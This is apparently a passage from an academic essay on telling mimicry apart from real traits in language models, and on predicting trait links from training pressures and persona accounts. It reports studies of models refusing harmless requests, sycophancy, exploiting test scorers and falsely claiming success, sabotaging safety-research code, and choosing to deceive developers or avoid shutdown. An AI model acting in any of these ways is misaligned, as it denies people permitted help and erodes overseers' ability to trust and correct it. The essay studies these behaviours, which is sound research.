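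Gaming doesn't require an intention to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that shows a pained face when a trainee doctor presses on it, so that trainees can learn how much force to use. A pained face is good evidence of pain in a person, but the robot's shows only that someone is pressing on it, because its designers programmed it to respond that way.

Birch (2024) argues in *Testing for Sentience in AI* that using markers makes sense only if the whole set is much more likely to appear with sentience than without it, which is a condition on the likelihood ratio. The condition holds for animals. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Worry About Sentient AI*, he says that nobody studying a mouse has to worry that it has learned what humans find persuasive. The condition fails for a system whose training data describe the markers, and adding more markers won't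 help.

The same difficulty weakens Campbell and Fiske's advice to look for agreement between different kinds of measure. Agreement is good evidence when the measures have no common source of error. A language model's responses to a questionnaire, an interview and a role-played scene all draw on human text, so they can agree because of that text rather than because the model has the trait.

Publishing a test also weakens it. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that is asked for soldering-iron advertisements and instead pleads for recognition of its feelings. They point out that their essay, which includes the full plea, will end up in the training data of later models.

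They propose looking beneath behaviour at the kinds of computation a system performs, which it can't copy from text in the same way. They admit that no existing theory of consciousness is ready for this. All the leading theories rest on human evidence, which doesn't separate what is essential to consciousness from what happens to be true of human brains. Birch adds that researchers still lack reliable access to the algorithms that language models have learned.

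### Training for human likeness

Mimicry can arise unintentionally, but it becomes much more likely once developers score models on their resemblance to people, because they can then train a model until it scores well, or try twenty versions and release the most human-like. After that, the probability of finding a human pattern is near 1 whether or not the construct is present. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so finding the pattern barely changes the odds that the model has the construct.

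Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLLM*, used the same body of psychology to train models and to score them. They listed 100 personality traits and 144 tendencies that situations bring out, such as the spotlight effect, where people overestimate how much others notice them. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised about 12,000 papers on these 244 patterns. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 11,359 scenes in which characters display the patterns, and Claude wrote the conversations, including each character's inner thoughts in brackets. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3, an open model, on most of this material.

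Another model, GPT-5-mini, did the scoring on a scale from −100 to 100, using a checklist of 12 to 15 behaviours for each pattern and a second checklist for how several patterns should combine in a given scene. The smaller Qwen3 model's score rose from 18.6 to 25.7 on single patterns and from 54.4 to 70.3 on combinations. The larger model's score rose from 26.0 to 32.8 on single patterns and from 65.8 to 73.6 on combinations. The tests included patterns left out of training, so the gains are not just recall of particular scenes.

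Wang and colleagues want more convincing characters for role-play, and their method is a sensible way to get them. But finding the spotlight effect in one of these models would not be evidence that language models become self-conscious. The bracketed thoughts are not evidence of this either, because they are part of the text that the models learned to write. Wang and colleagues say they aim to go beyond shallow mimicry to the processes behind behaviour, yet their checklists score only the text.

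A model meant to stand in for people should be scored on how closely it resembles them. A digital twin is a language model that is given a person's earlier survey answers and then answers new questions as that person would. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, therefore used human answers as their standard. Across 17 tasks, the twins' answers were 68 to 72 per cent accurate. But correlations between twins and people on individual questions were mostly below .30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

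The twins also missed many well-known human biases. Of 16 effects that appeared in the human sample, the models reproduced between 5 and 11. All models except one showed the reverse of the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with a poor investment because they have already spent money on it. People's estimates also drift towards a number they have just seen, but Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number of African countries, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases. Psychologists have written about both biases at length, so a model may not show a pattern even when its training text describes it. This is a reason to set the probability of a human pattern under mimicry below 1 in the worked example.

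On the Big Five personality traits, the twins came closer. One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, reproduced the expected five groups of items however much the researchers told it about each person. But no twin reached metric invariance with people. More than half the items had clearly different loadings, often higher in the twins. Higher loadings mean that the twins' answers to related items are more consistent with each other than people's answers are, as one would expect from a model that works from written descriptions of types of people, since such descriptions are more consistent than real people.

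Zhang and Ma treat every gap between twin and person as an error to correct. A researcher studying a model's own traits can't do this, because a gap may be the first sign of how the model differs from people.

### Whether a learned disposition is real

A trait can be real even if a model picked it up from human writing. A child who learns courtesy by copying her parents is courteous. Similarly, if a model learned from millions of online arguments to back down when someone objects, and it does so with different users and on unfamiliar subjects, then it has that tendency. Cronbach and Meehl's definition of a construct sets no condition on where the attribute came from. Persona accounts treat the Assistant as a character learned from human text, so they would also lead us to expect traits that are both human-like and real.

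This reply works better for some constructs than others. Sycophancy is a way of behaving, so a model that behaves that way consistently is sycophantic. But the robotic patient isn't in pain, however reliably it grimaces. Anxiety is harder to classify because it combines behaviour such as excessive caution with a feeling, and the reply covers only the behaviour.

A model can have a disposition even if it learned from human text. But a human-like questionnaire profile is still weak evidence that it has one, since a model that only describes the trait could produce the same profile. In *The Personality Illusion*, instructions to act agreeably changed the models' self-descriptions far more than their behaviour. To claim a disposition, a researcher has to show it in situations where copying descriptions of people would not be enough to produce the behaviour.

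### Checks that separate mimicry from a disposition

Cases where human theory and a model-specific theory lead to different predictions are worth examining. Take a game in which a light comes up red 70 per cent of the time and green the rest. Many people guess red on about 70 per cent of turns, although guessing red every time would win more often. In Zhang and Ma's data, 30 per cent of people and all the models chose the option that wins most often. Someone could have predicted the models' choices from how they are trained, because developers reward correct answers. Mimicry can't explain those choices, since copying people would have produced the human mistake. The result counts equally against the idea that the models share the human disposition.

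Researchers can also study traits that nobody has written about. Suppose that when a request has several parts, certain models deal with the last part first. Psychologists have no scale for this habit, and novelists don't give it to their characters. If a theory of how models process long inputs predicts that the same models will forget instructions from early in a conversation, and they do, the models had no human pattern to copy. Researchers could even create the habit by training one copy of a model on examples of it and leaving a second copy unchanged for comparison.

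The missing-word task that Han, Song and colleagues used can partly check whether a questionnaire is new to a model, because a model that restores an item's exact words was probably trained on it. Later models may be trained on the items and results once researchers publish them, so it makes sense to keep some items private.

Testing a model's behaviour is better than asking it to describe itself, mainly because the model can tell what a questionnaire item such as "I change my mind to please people" is about. A programming task in which the user confidently insists on a wrong correction measures the same tendency without naming it. Such tests can still go wrong if the scenario is familiar and has a well-known right response. The choice of judge also matters, because a model's self-reports may agree more with ratings by other AI systems than with ratings by people.

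In an intervention, researchers change one trait and measure what happens to the others. The easiest method, telling the model what to be, is also the least informative. Zhang and Ma illustrate the problem with age. A person's age is a fact independent of any survey, but telling a model that it is 65 may also imply that it is retired, in poorer health and on a lower income, because these go together in text. Likewise, telling a model that it is anxious prompts whatever traits writers associate with anxious people. If it then becomes more cautious, mimicry and a real link between anxiety and caution explain the change equally well.

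Researchers can avoid the instruction by training the model on one narrow behaviour or by steering it, which means adding a chosen direction to its internal activations. They should then compare the altered model with the original on tasks that never mention the trait. Steering may still carry some of the same associations, because researchers often find the direction by contrasting text about anxious people with text about calm ones. If a model-specific theory correctly predicted a change in a behaviour that writers don't connect with anxiety, that change would be much harder to attribute to associations in human writing.

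## Predicting relations from how models are trained

Training is the most direct source of predictions that don't come from human writing. Behaviour that earns a better score in training tends to become more common, whether or not the developers wanted it. If one kind of training makes two behaviours more common, models that received more of it should show more of both.

### From pressures to links

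A pressure is any feature of training that consistently makes a behaviour more or less common. Researchers can list the pressures in a model's training and the behaviours each should raise or lower, then predict a relation between any two behaviours that share a pressure. The relation is positive if the pressure moves both in the same direction and negative if it moves them in opposite directions. Behaviours with no pressure in common should be unrelated.

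The arithmetic resembles the equation for a test item. Let P be the strength of a pressure, measured in standard deviations across a group of models, and let two behaviours depend on it:

B₁ = a₁P + e₁

B₂ = a₂P + e₂

a₁ is how many standard deviations the first behaviour rises when P rises by one standard deviation, and e₁ is everything else that affects that behaviour. If nothing else connects the two behaviours, their correlation is a₁ × a₂. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation is .30. If the pressure P lowered the second behaviour by the same amount instead, the correlation would be −.30. Researchers can sometimes look up or set P, unlike a hidden trait.

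A training pressure that affects two behaviours produces a correlation between them only among models that differ in that pressure. If all developers rewarded flattery equally, every model might flatter its users, but that pressure would produce no correlation between flattery and anything else. Most behaviours also respond to several pressures, whose effects can add up or cancel.

### Text prediction

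Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word, and this affects how they do on tasks that seem unrelated. McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks like decoding a simple cipher, where only one answer is correct and its probability should not matter.

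Bayes' rule shows why:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

The last term is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, regardless of the prompt. If a model applied the cipher's rule perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer, so the last term would make no difference. When a model applies the rule imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and the last term favours the most ordinary sentence among them.

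GPT-4 decoded the cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was not. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the same researchers also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected accuracy. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53 per cent when it was not. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97 per cent accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

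OpenAI then released o1, which it had also trained to reason through problems step by step. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version on some of the same tasks. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. Earlier models had also done worse on rare versions of a task, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order. This gap mostly disappeared for o1 but came back when the researchers made the sorting harder by choosing words that all began with the same letter. Even where o1 was almost always right, it sometimes wrote far more reasoning text for the rare version. Stronger models now make few errors on tasks this simple, so the length of their reasoning may be a more sensitive measure than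 accuracy.

These results suggest a construct that could be called sensitivity to answer probability. A model whose accuracy falls sharply on improbable answers in one task should show a similar fall in others. McCoy and colleagues compared probable and improbable answers within each model, so to establish the link, researchers would also need to check whether the models with the largest falls in counting have the largest falls in decoding.

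### Human preference ratings

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to choose between two replies, train a reward model to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to any behaviour. In the idealised case, the probability of a reply y after training is

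π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(βr(y))

where π₀(y) is its probability before RLHF, r(y) is its reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the model's original replies, it goes together with high values of exp(βr).

Suppose a hypothetical model endorses a user's false belief in 20 per cent of its replies, and endorsing it always earns one more point of reward than correcting it. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 2.72, which raises the rate to 40 per cent. With β = 2, the rate reaches 65 per cent. If corrections earned the extra point instead, training at β = 1 would cut the rate to about 8 per cent.

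Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of N replies made endorsement more common on those prompts as N grew, and rarer on the others.

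The same mathematics also predicts that RLHF will add the most sycophancy on subjects where the model was already undecided. If p is the share of replies that endorsed the error before RLHF, the change in p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never endorsed the error.

Reward models also favour a confident tone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, and all significantly preferred a wrong answer stated without hedging to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer had that introduction, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

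Raters also tend to prefer longer replies, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), and models learn to exploit this bias. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard RLHF doubled the average reply length of the open model Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that corrected for length kept replies at 1,178 tokens while raising the quality score from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra text was unnecessary.

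This pressure should therefore make sycophancy, overconfidence and wordiness rise together. But the link can change once developers act against one of the three. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on every token. The replies got shorter, but they also sounded more confident and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Across these runs length and confidence moved in opposite directions, whereas a researcher who knew only that the models had gone through RLHF, which can reward both, would have expected them to rise together.

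### Safety training

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and these models sometimes refuse harmless ones, such as how to kill a computer process. Whether the two kinds of refusal rise together depends on what the training changed.

Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 1.5, the model refuses 69 per cent of dangerous requests and 7 per cent of harmless ones. Training that only rewards refusal lowers the threshold. If it falls to 1, the model refuses 84 per cent of dangerous requests and 16 per cent of harmless ones. Training that includes harmless requests with alarming words might help the model tell the two kinds apart. If the dangerous average rose to 3 and the threshold to 1.8, the model would refuse 88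 per cent of dangerous requests but only 4 per cent of harmless ones. The two refusal rates are therefore positively related among models that differ in threshold and negatively related among models that differ in how well they tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

A model's training may also lead it to refuse often but hedge little. This combination would be odd in a person, because cautious people tend both to decline risky requests and to qualify doubtful statements. Safety training makes refusals more common, while preference ratings reduce hedging, so the same model may refuse a harmless chemistry question and then state a wrong date with complete confidence.

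### Automatically scored tasks

When a program grades a model's code by running tests, the model can earn the reward by writing code that works or by writing code that only returns the expected answers for those tests. If the program rewards both equally, training strengthens both.

A model has to try a trick before training can strengthen it. If it does so with probability p on each attempt, the chance that the trick turns up at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1 per cent, that is 6 per cent for 64 attempts and 63 per cent for 1,000. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an experiment in which models bet on a key that usually works or a hammer that the situation occasionally requires. When successful uses of the hammer were rare in training, the small probability that the models had given it fell by a quarter to a half. Two runs with identical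 settings could also end with opposite results. This training pressure should therefore predict the average of many training runs better than the behaviour of any one model.

Falsely claiming success is a separate behaviour from exploiting the scorer. If the program checks only the code, the accompanying message does not affect the reward. If a rater or another model also grades the message, confidently reporting success will usually earn more reward than admitting failure. The two behaviours should therefore increase together, but mainly in models whose training rewarded both the code and the message.

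Reinforcement learning with automatic scoring may also narrow a model's range of solutions. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), it strengthens the correct solutions a model was already most likely to give and suppresses other correct ones. Models with more of this training should therefore solve problems in fewer ways, as well as exploit scorers more often. Whether exploiting a scorer also makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations is a question for persona accounts.

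### Clusters without a human name

The four pressures group together behaviours that theories of human traits and abilities keep apart.

| Behaviours that should go together | Shared pressure | Where human theory would put them |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting when the answer is 29, misreading a cipher when the message is unusual | Text prediction | Separate skills with numbers and with codes |
| Endorsing a user's false belief, stating wrong answers without hedging | Preference ratings | Agreeableness covers the first but not the second |
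| Refusing dangerous requests, refusing harmless ones that contain alarming words | Safety training that only rewards refusal | Caution, which would also predict more hedging |
| Passing tests by a trick, solving problems in fewer ways | Automatic scoring | Dishonesty and low creativity, which are separate traits |

The third row has an ordinary name, "caution", but that name leads to a false prediction. In the other rows, a researcher starting from human theory would have no reason to measure the two behaviours together.

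### Changing the training text

Researchers can test these predictions by changing a model's training and measuring how its traits change. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) gave copies of one base model, Llama-3-8B, extra training on different texts. This produced eleven variants, including one trained on court opinions, one on classic literature, and one on medical papers and Wikipedia. Each variant then answered a Big Five questionnaire of about 1,000 items on a five-point scale.

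The scores changed little, by at most 0.42 points. Extraversion fell in all eleven variants, whatever text they were trained on, so further training of any kind may have caused much of the change. The original model's scores lay between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44. A model that picked among the five options at random would score 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1.41, so the questionnaire may have measured hardly any consistent tendency in the original model.

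Wang, Zhuang and Liu also link features of the training text to traits. They attribute extraversion to the share of commands in the text, but the variant trained on mathematics, whose text had the most commands, scored 2.99, below the original model's 3.33. Their correlations between extraversion and scores on a hard knowledge test reached .43 for science and .48 for social science, but with about a dozen models, a correlation must be near .6 to be statistically significant. Varying the text while keeping the starting model fixed is a good design, but the results support few links.

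Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the training text on a larger scale and measured choices instead of self-descriptions. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

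The researchers then put each model in 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these scenarios. They used the rest, which were based on textbooks, to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, new situations |
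|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new situations, but the documents about bad behaviour had no clear effect. The change from 45 to 51 per cent could mean that the model became less decided, since guessing would give 50 per cent, and the change did not appear in the new situations.

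All four models then received the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model trained on text about good AI. The model trained on text about bad AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

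In the same experiment, misaligned choices fell by 36 percentage points, but Big Five scores barely moved, so the better-behaved model described itself as hardly more agreeable or conscientious. Scores on two darker traits, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, did fall, as human theory would predict. The scenarios combined sycophancy, deception, power seeking and other behaviours into one total, so the main result can't show which of them moved together. Each model also took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition and couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

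### Holding compute fixed

Outside such experiments, researchers usually compare existing models, which differ in much more than the pressure being studied. The main confound is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Models with more of it score higher on many tests at once, so tests of reasoning, memory and coding will correlate across models even if no theory connects them. Sühr and colleagues raised this worry about intelligence benchmarks. The same problem affects traits. Earlier studies that Shapira and colleagues cite found that sycophancy tends to rise with model size, so it could correlate positively with reasoning without either affecting the other.

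If researchers know each model's compute, they can estimate the correlation that remains when compute is held fixed. For tests x and y and compute c, this partial correlation is

r(xy·c) = (r(xy) − r(xc) × r(yc)) ÷ √((1 − r(xc)²)(1 − r(yc)²))

Suppose two tests correlate at .60 with each other, and at .80 and .70 with compute. Their partial correlation controlling for compute is .09, so compute accounts for nearly all of the correlation between them.

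But developers rarely disclose compute, and researchers may have to use a stand-in, such as the number of weights. If the stand-in shares 70 per cent of its variation with true compute, the same calculation gives .35 instead of .09, so most of the confound remains and the link looks real. Controlling for a general ability benchmark instead can remove too much, because the benchmark may partly measure the reasoning that the researcher wanted to study.

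Comparing models that differ in training pressure but have the same compute is safer. Researchers can compare versions of one model before and after a stage of post-training, or train copies from the same starting point with one ingredient changed, as both Tice and colleagues and Wang, Zhuang and Liu did. If training on automatically scored tasks increases both scorer exploitation and false claims in copies of one model, compute can't explain the link, provided the comparison copy received an equal amount of other training. Large collections of released models can still help check whether a link holds more widely, though many of these models share a base or a developer and so aren't independent cases.

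### Undisclosed training and reversed effects

Predicting relations between traits from training pressures requires knowing what those pressures were, and outsiders don't know this for most commercial models. McCoy and colleagues note that the details of how o1 works are not public. They had to assume that it was trained extensively on next-word prediction, which was safe. It is much harder to guess how many human ratings a developer collected, what the raters were told to look for, or which tasks a program graded.

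If researchers infer from a model's flattery that its raters rewarded flattery, their prediction that the model will flatter can't fail. The inferred training pressure has to predict some other behaviour, such as overconfidence, before it counts as evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with published training data, including those that Tice and colleagues released, but these models are much weaker than the leading commercial systems and may respond differently to the same pressure.

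Even when researchers know the training pressure, its effect can reverse as it gets stronger. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the effect of weak optimisation depends on the average reward, while the effect of strong optimisation depends on the rare replies with extreme rewards. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99 per cent of the replies that endorse a false belief score −0.5 and 1 per cent score 5, so endorsement scores worse on average. If the model initially endorses the belief in 20 per cent of its replies, weak training (β = 0.1) lowers that rate to about 19 per cent, but stronger training (β = 1) raises it to about 34 per cent.

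Training pressures can also reverse as developers revise their methods. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model gave higher scores to long answers, whereas several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes so much lower that a short wrong answer outscored a long correct one. Developers had trained the newer ones on data chosen to remove the bias towards length. Sycophancy and wordiness could therefore be positively correlated among models trained with the older kind of reward model and negatively correlated among those trained with the newer kind, and a study that pooled the two groups might find no correlation. Researchers can guard against this by stating the range of training conditions over which they expect a correlation to hold, and by measuring both behaviours at several points within that range.

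## Predicting relations from persona accounts

Persona accounts link two behaviours when the same kind of character would do both, whereas training pressures link them when the same scorer rewards both. A language model learns to write many characters, so an example that teaches it one behaviour also changes which character it is likely to write, and that character has other traits too.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to keep secret its system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation). The chatbot could reply that it has no system prompt, or that it can't share the prompt. Both replies keep the secret, so a scorer that checks only for leaks rewards them equally. But an honest character would not deny that the prompt exists. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) therefore predicts that training the chatbot to deny having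 a prompt makes it more willing to lie about other things.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They claim that a base model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, because predicting text about them requires it. They also claim that post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

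Persona accounts build on earlier ideas. Andreas (2022) argued that a language model infers the beliefs and goals of a text's author to predict the rest of the text. The pseudonymous writer janus (2022) described the model as a simulator, distinct from the characters that appear in its output. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) proposed treating chatbots as playing roles, so that people can talk about what a chatbot "believes" without attributing beliefs to the underlying system.

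The model comes with a rule for predicting what training will do. Each training example pairs an input x with an output y. A researcher asks what sort of character would give y in reply to x, and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. In terms of probability:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

P(c) is the weight the model gives to character c before the example, and P(y | x, c) is the chance that c would reply to x with y. Suppose a user asks for ordinary code and the reply contains a security hole that nobody requested. With invented numbers:

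| Character | Weight before | Chance of adding the hole | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent helper | 90% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 20% | 51% | 36% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 80% | 23% | 63% |

Real training moves the weights much less per example, but in the same direction. Saboteurs in stories and news reports also lie and threaten people, so the model should do more of both, even though no training example contained a lie or a threat.

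### From characters to links

The same reasoning gives the sign of a link. Let L(c) be the probability that character c would have produced all the training examples, and B(c) how strongly c shows some other trait. If we average over characters, using their weights before training, then

average B after training = average B before + Cov(B, L) ÷ average L

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when B and L tend to be high in the same characters. So the other trait rises exactly when the characters more likely to have produced the training examples tend to have more of it. Shapira and colleagues' result for human feedback has the same form, with a function of the reward in place of L.

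Traits should therefore go together in a model as they do among the characters in its training text, which may not be how they go together in people. Clever machines in fiction are often dangerous, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though cleverness is a poor guide to whether a person is dangerous. These characters matter because post-training teaches the model that the Assistant is an AI. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They think it is extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal.

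Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Tice and colleagues added documents about AI systems to the training text. According to Marks and colleagues, documents about badly behaved AIs made the resulting assistant behave worse and documents about well-behaved AIs made it behave better, as the account predicts. Tice and colleagues' results show a much larger effect from the documents about good behaviour.

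### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

The best-known evidence for the account comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who gave GPT-4o further training (fine-tuning) on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for instance saying that AIs should rule over humans, while the original model gave almost none. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

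They also trained a copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this comparison as the control that defines the phenomenon. The persona rule explains the result, because a competent helper, a careless programmer and a saboteur would all supply insecure code to a teacher who asked for it. The code is therefore not evidence of which one is replying, and the weights in the table do not change.

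Reward hacking, in which a model exploits the program that scores its work, can have the same effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks used in Anthropic's training. The model then sabotaged code for safety research in about 12 per cent of attempts and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers changed the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

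Inoculation prompting adds a sentence to the request so that a bad output no longer implies a bad character. It distinguishes the persona account from a simple account based on training pressures. The reward and the cheating are the same with or without the added sentence, so training pressure alone gives no reason to expect the sabotage to change.

Another group of links would be hard to find in any theory of human traits. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those bird names is more likely to have lived then. They also trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model behaved like the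 evil Terminator of that film.

In the discussion that followed the essay by Marks and colleagues, one critic doubted that the persona account would have predicted these results in advance. The critic argued that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but badly taught, so the account could also have explained a fine-tuned model that stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the training code did not look like ordinary mistakes. The model filled in only a few lines each time, and those lines always contained a vulnerability. By the co-author's estimate, about a sixth of the examples gave every user full access to a file for no reason. The co-author added that the account only requires malicious behaviour to become more common than before, and that such behaviour is still rare in these models.

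In the invented table, two examples raise the saboteur's weight from 10 to 63 per cent because saboteurs add the security holes four times as often as careless programmers do. If both added them equally often, the examples would not distinguish the two, and no amount of training could raise the saboteur's weight above 10 per cent. So the account predicts that different kinds of insecure code will produce different amounts of misalignment, and a researcher could test this by varying the code.

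The critic admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away, but wanted surprising predictions made in advance, not explanations of known results.

### Estimating the links from a base model

To make such a prediction, a researcher needs to know how traits correlate among a model's characters before training begins. The researcher could give a base model several hundred openings, such as interviews, forum threads and scenes from novels, each introducing a new character. The model would then continue each text so that the character faces two separate situations, such as one that calls for honesty and one that calls for patience. Different judges should score the two situations, so that a character's honesty in one doesn't influence the rating of their patience in the other. The correlation between the two scores across characters is the predicted relation between the traits.

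A second method follows the persona rule more closely. The researcher shows the base model a text in which a character lies and a matched text in which the character tells the truth. The predicted link between lying and impatience is the difference in how impatient the character is afterwards in the two cases.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They put eight examples of a trait into a model's prompt and measured how its other traits changed, then fine-tuned the same model on examples of the trait and measured them again. The two sets of changes had a rank correlation (where 1 means the same order) of 0.67 in the base model Qwen3.5-9B-Base, but only 0.16 in the post-trained version. Examples in a prompt can therefore predict the effects of fine-tuning a base model fairly well, but this doesn't show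 whether estimates from a base model hold for the Assistant.

Other evidence suggests that much does carry over. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions found in unfinished base versions of OLMo-3, an open model, still changed the same four traits in the post-trained version. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

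In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven post-trained models with their base models (two of the seven shared a base model). They told each model to answer as a person with some attribute, such as a high tolerance for risk, and measured how far its answers moved when the attribute changed. Multiplying all of a base model's effects by one number accounted for 64 to 79 per cent of the squared size of the effects after post-training. The attributes that most affected the base model's answers therefore tended to have the most effect after post-training too.

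Researchers could also estimate the pattern without using a model. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) builds its personas from a public collection of personality ratings for more than 2,000 characters in film and television. Correlations between those ratings would show how traits go together in fiction, and researchers could compare them with the correlations in people. But the ratings reflect what viewers think of the characters, and they leave out the forum users, scientists and chatbots who appear in much of the training text.

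### Which characters the Assistant takes after

A plain average over all characters would probably predict the Assistant badly, because some characters influence it more than others. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers measured this by fine-tuning the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about humans. In half, a helpful character started talking about bees whenever someone said "don't". In the other half, a dismissive character started talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the two animals to check that neither was easier to learn.

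Afterwards, the Assistant adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's habit, so it had learned both habits.

In a test of the same method with GPT-4.1, the characters differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts. The Assistant adopted the habit of characters from universities such as Yale in 49.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 21.7 per cent for less prestigious universities. This difference would be hard to notice just by talking to the Assistant. Someone estimating links from a base model should therefore give more weight to characters who are helpful, polite and apparently well educated.

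In one of these experiments, training on one preference also shifted another. Some stories showed through body language that a helper enjoyed working on spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support, although the helper never said so. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent after neutral stories. It also chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books or films 61 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent, though no story mentioned puzzles. The link was weak in the other direction. Stories about helpers who disliked spreadsheets cut spreadsheet choices to 16 per cent but puzzle choices only to 32 per cent.

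*Story Imprinting* notes that these findings may conflict with the persona selection model. In training, a user asked for a story and the Assistant wrote one. Any competent assistant would write such a story on request, whatever its characters are like. If training only shifted the Assistant towards the sort of character who would write its responses, its own traits should hardly have changed. The persona selection model apparently needs an added rule that traits also pass to the Assistant from characters it only writes about, and more so if they resemble it.

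### How far one trait spreads

Emergent misalignment raises the question of how far a trained trait will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy. The rates followed a straight line after a transformation:

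Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

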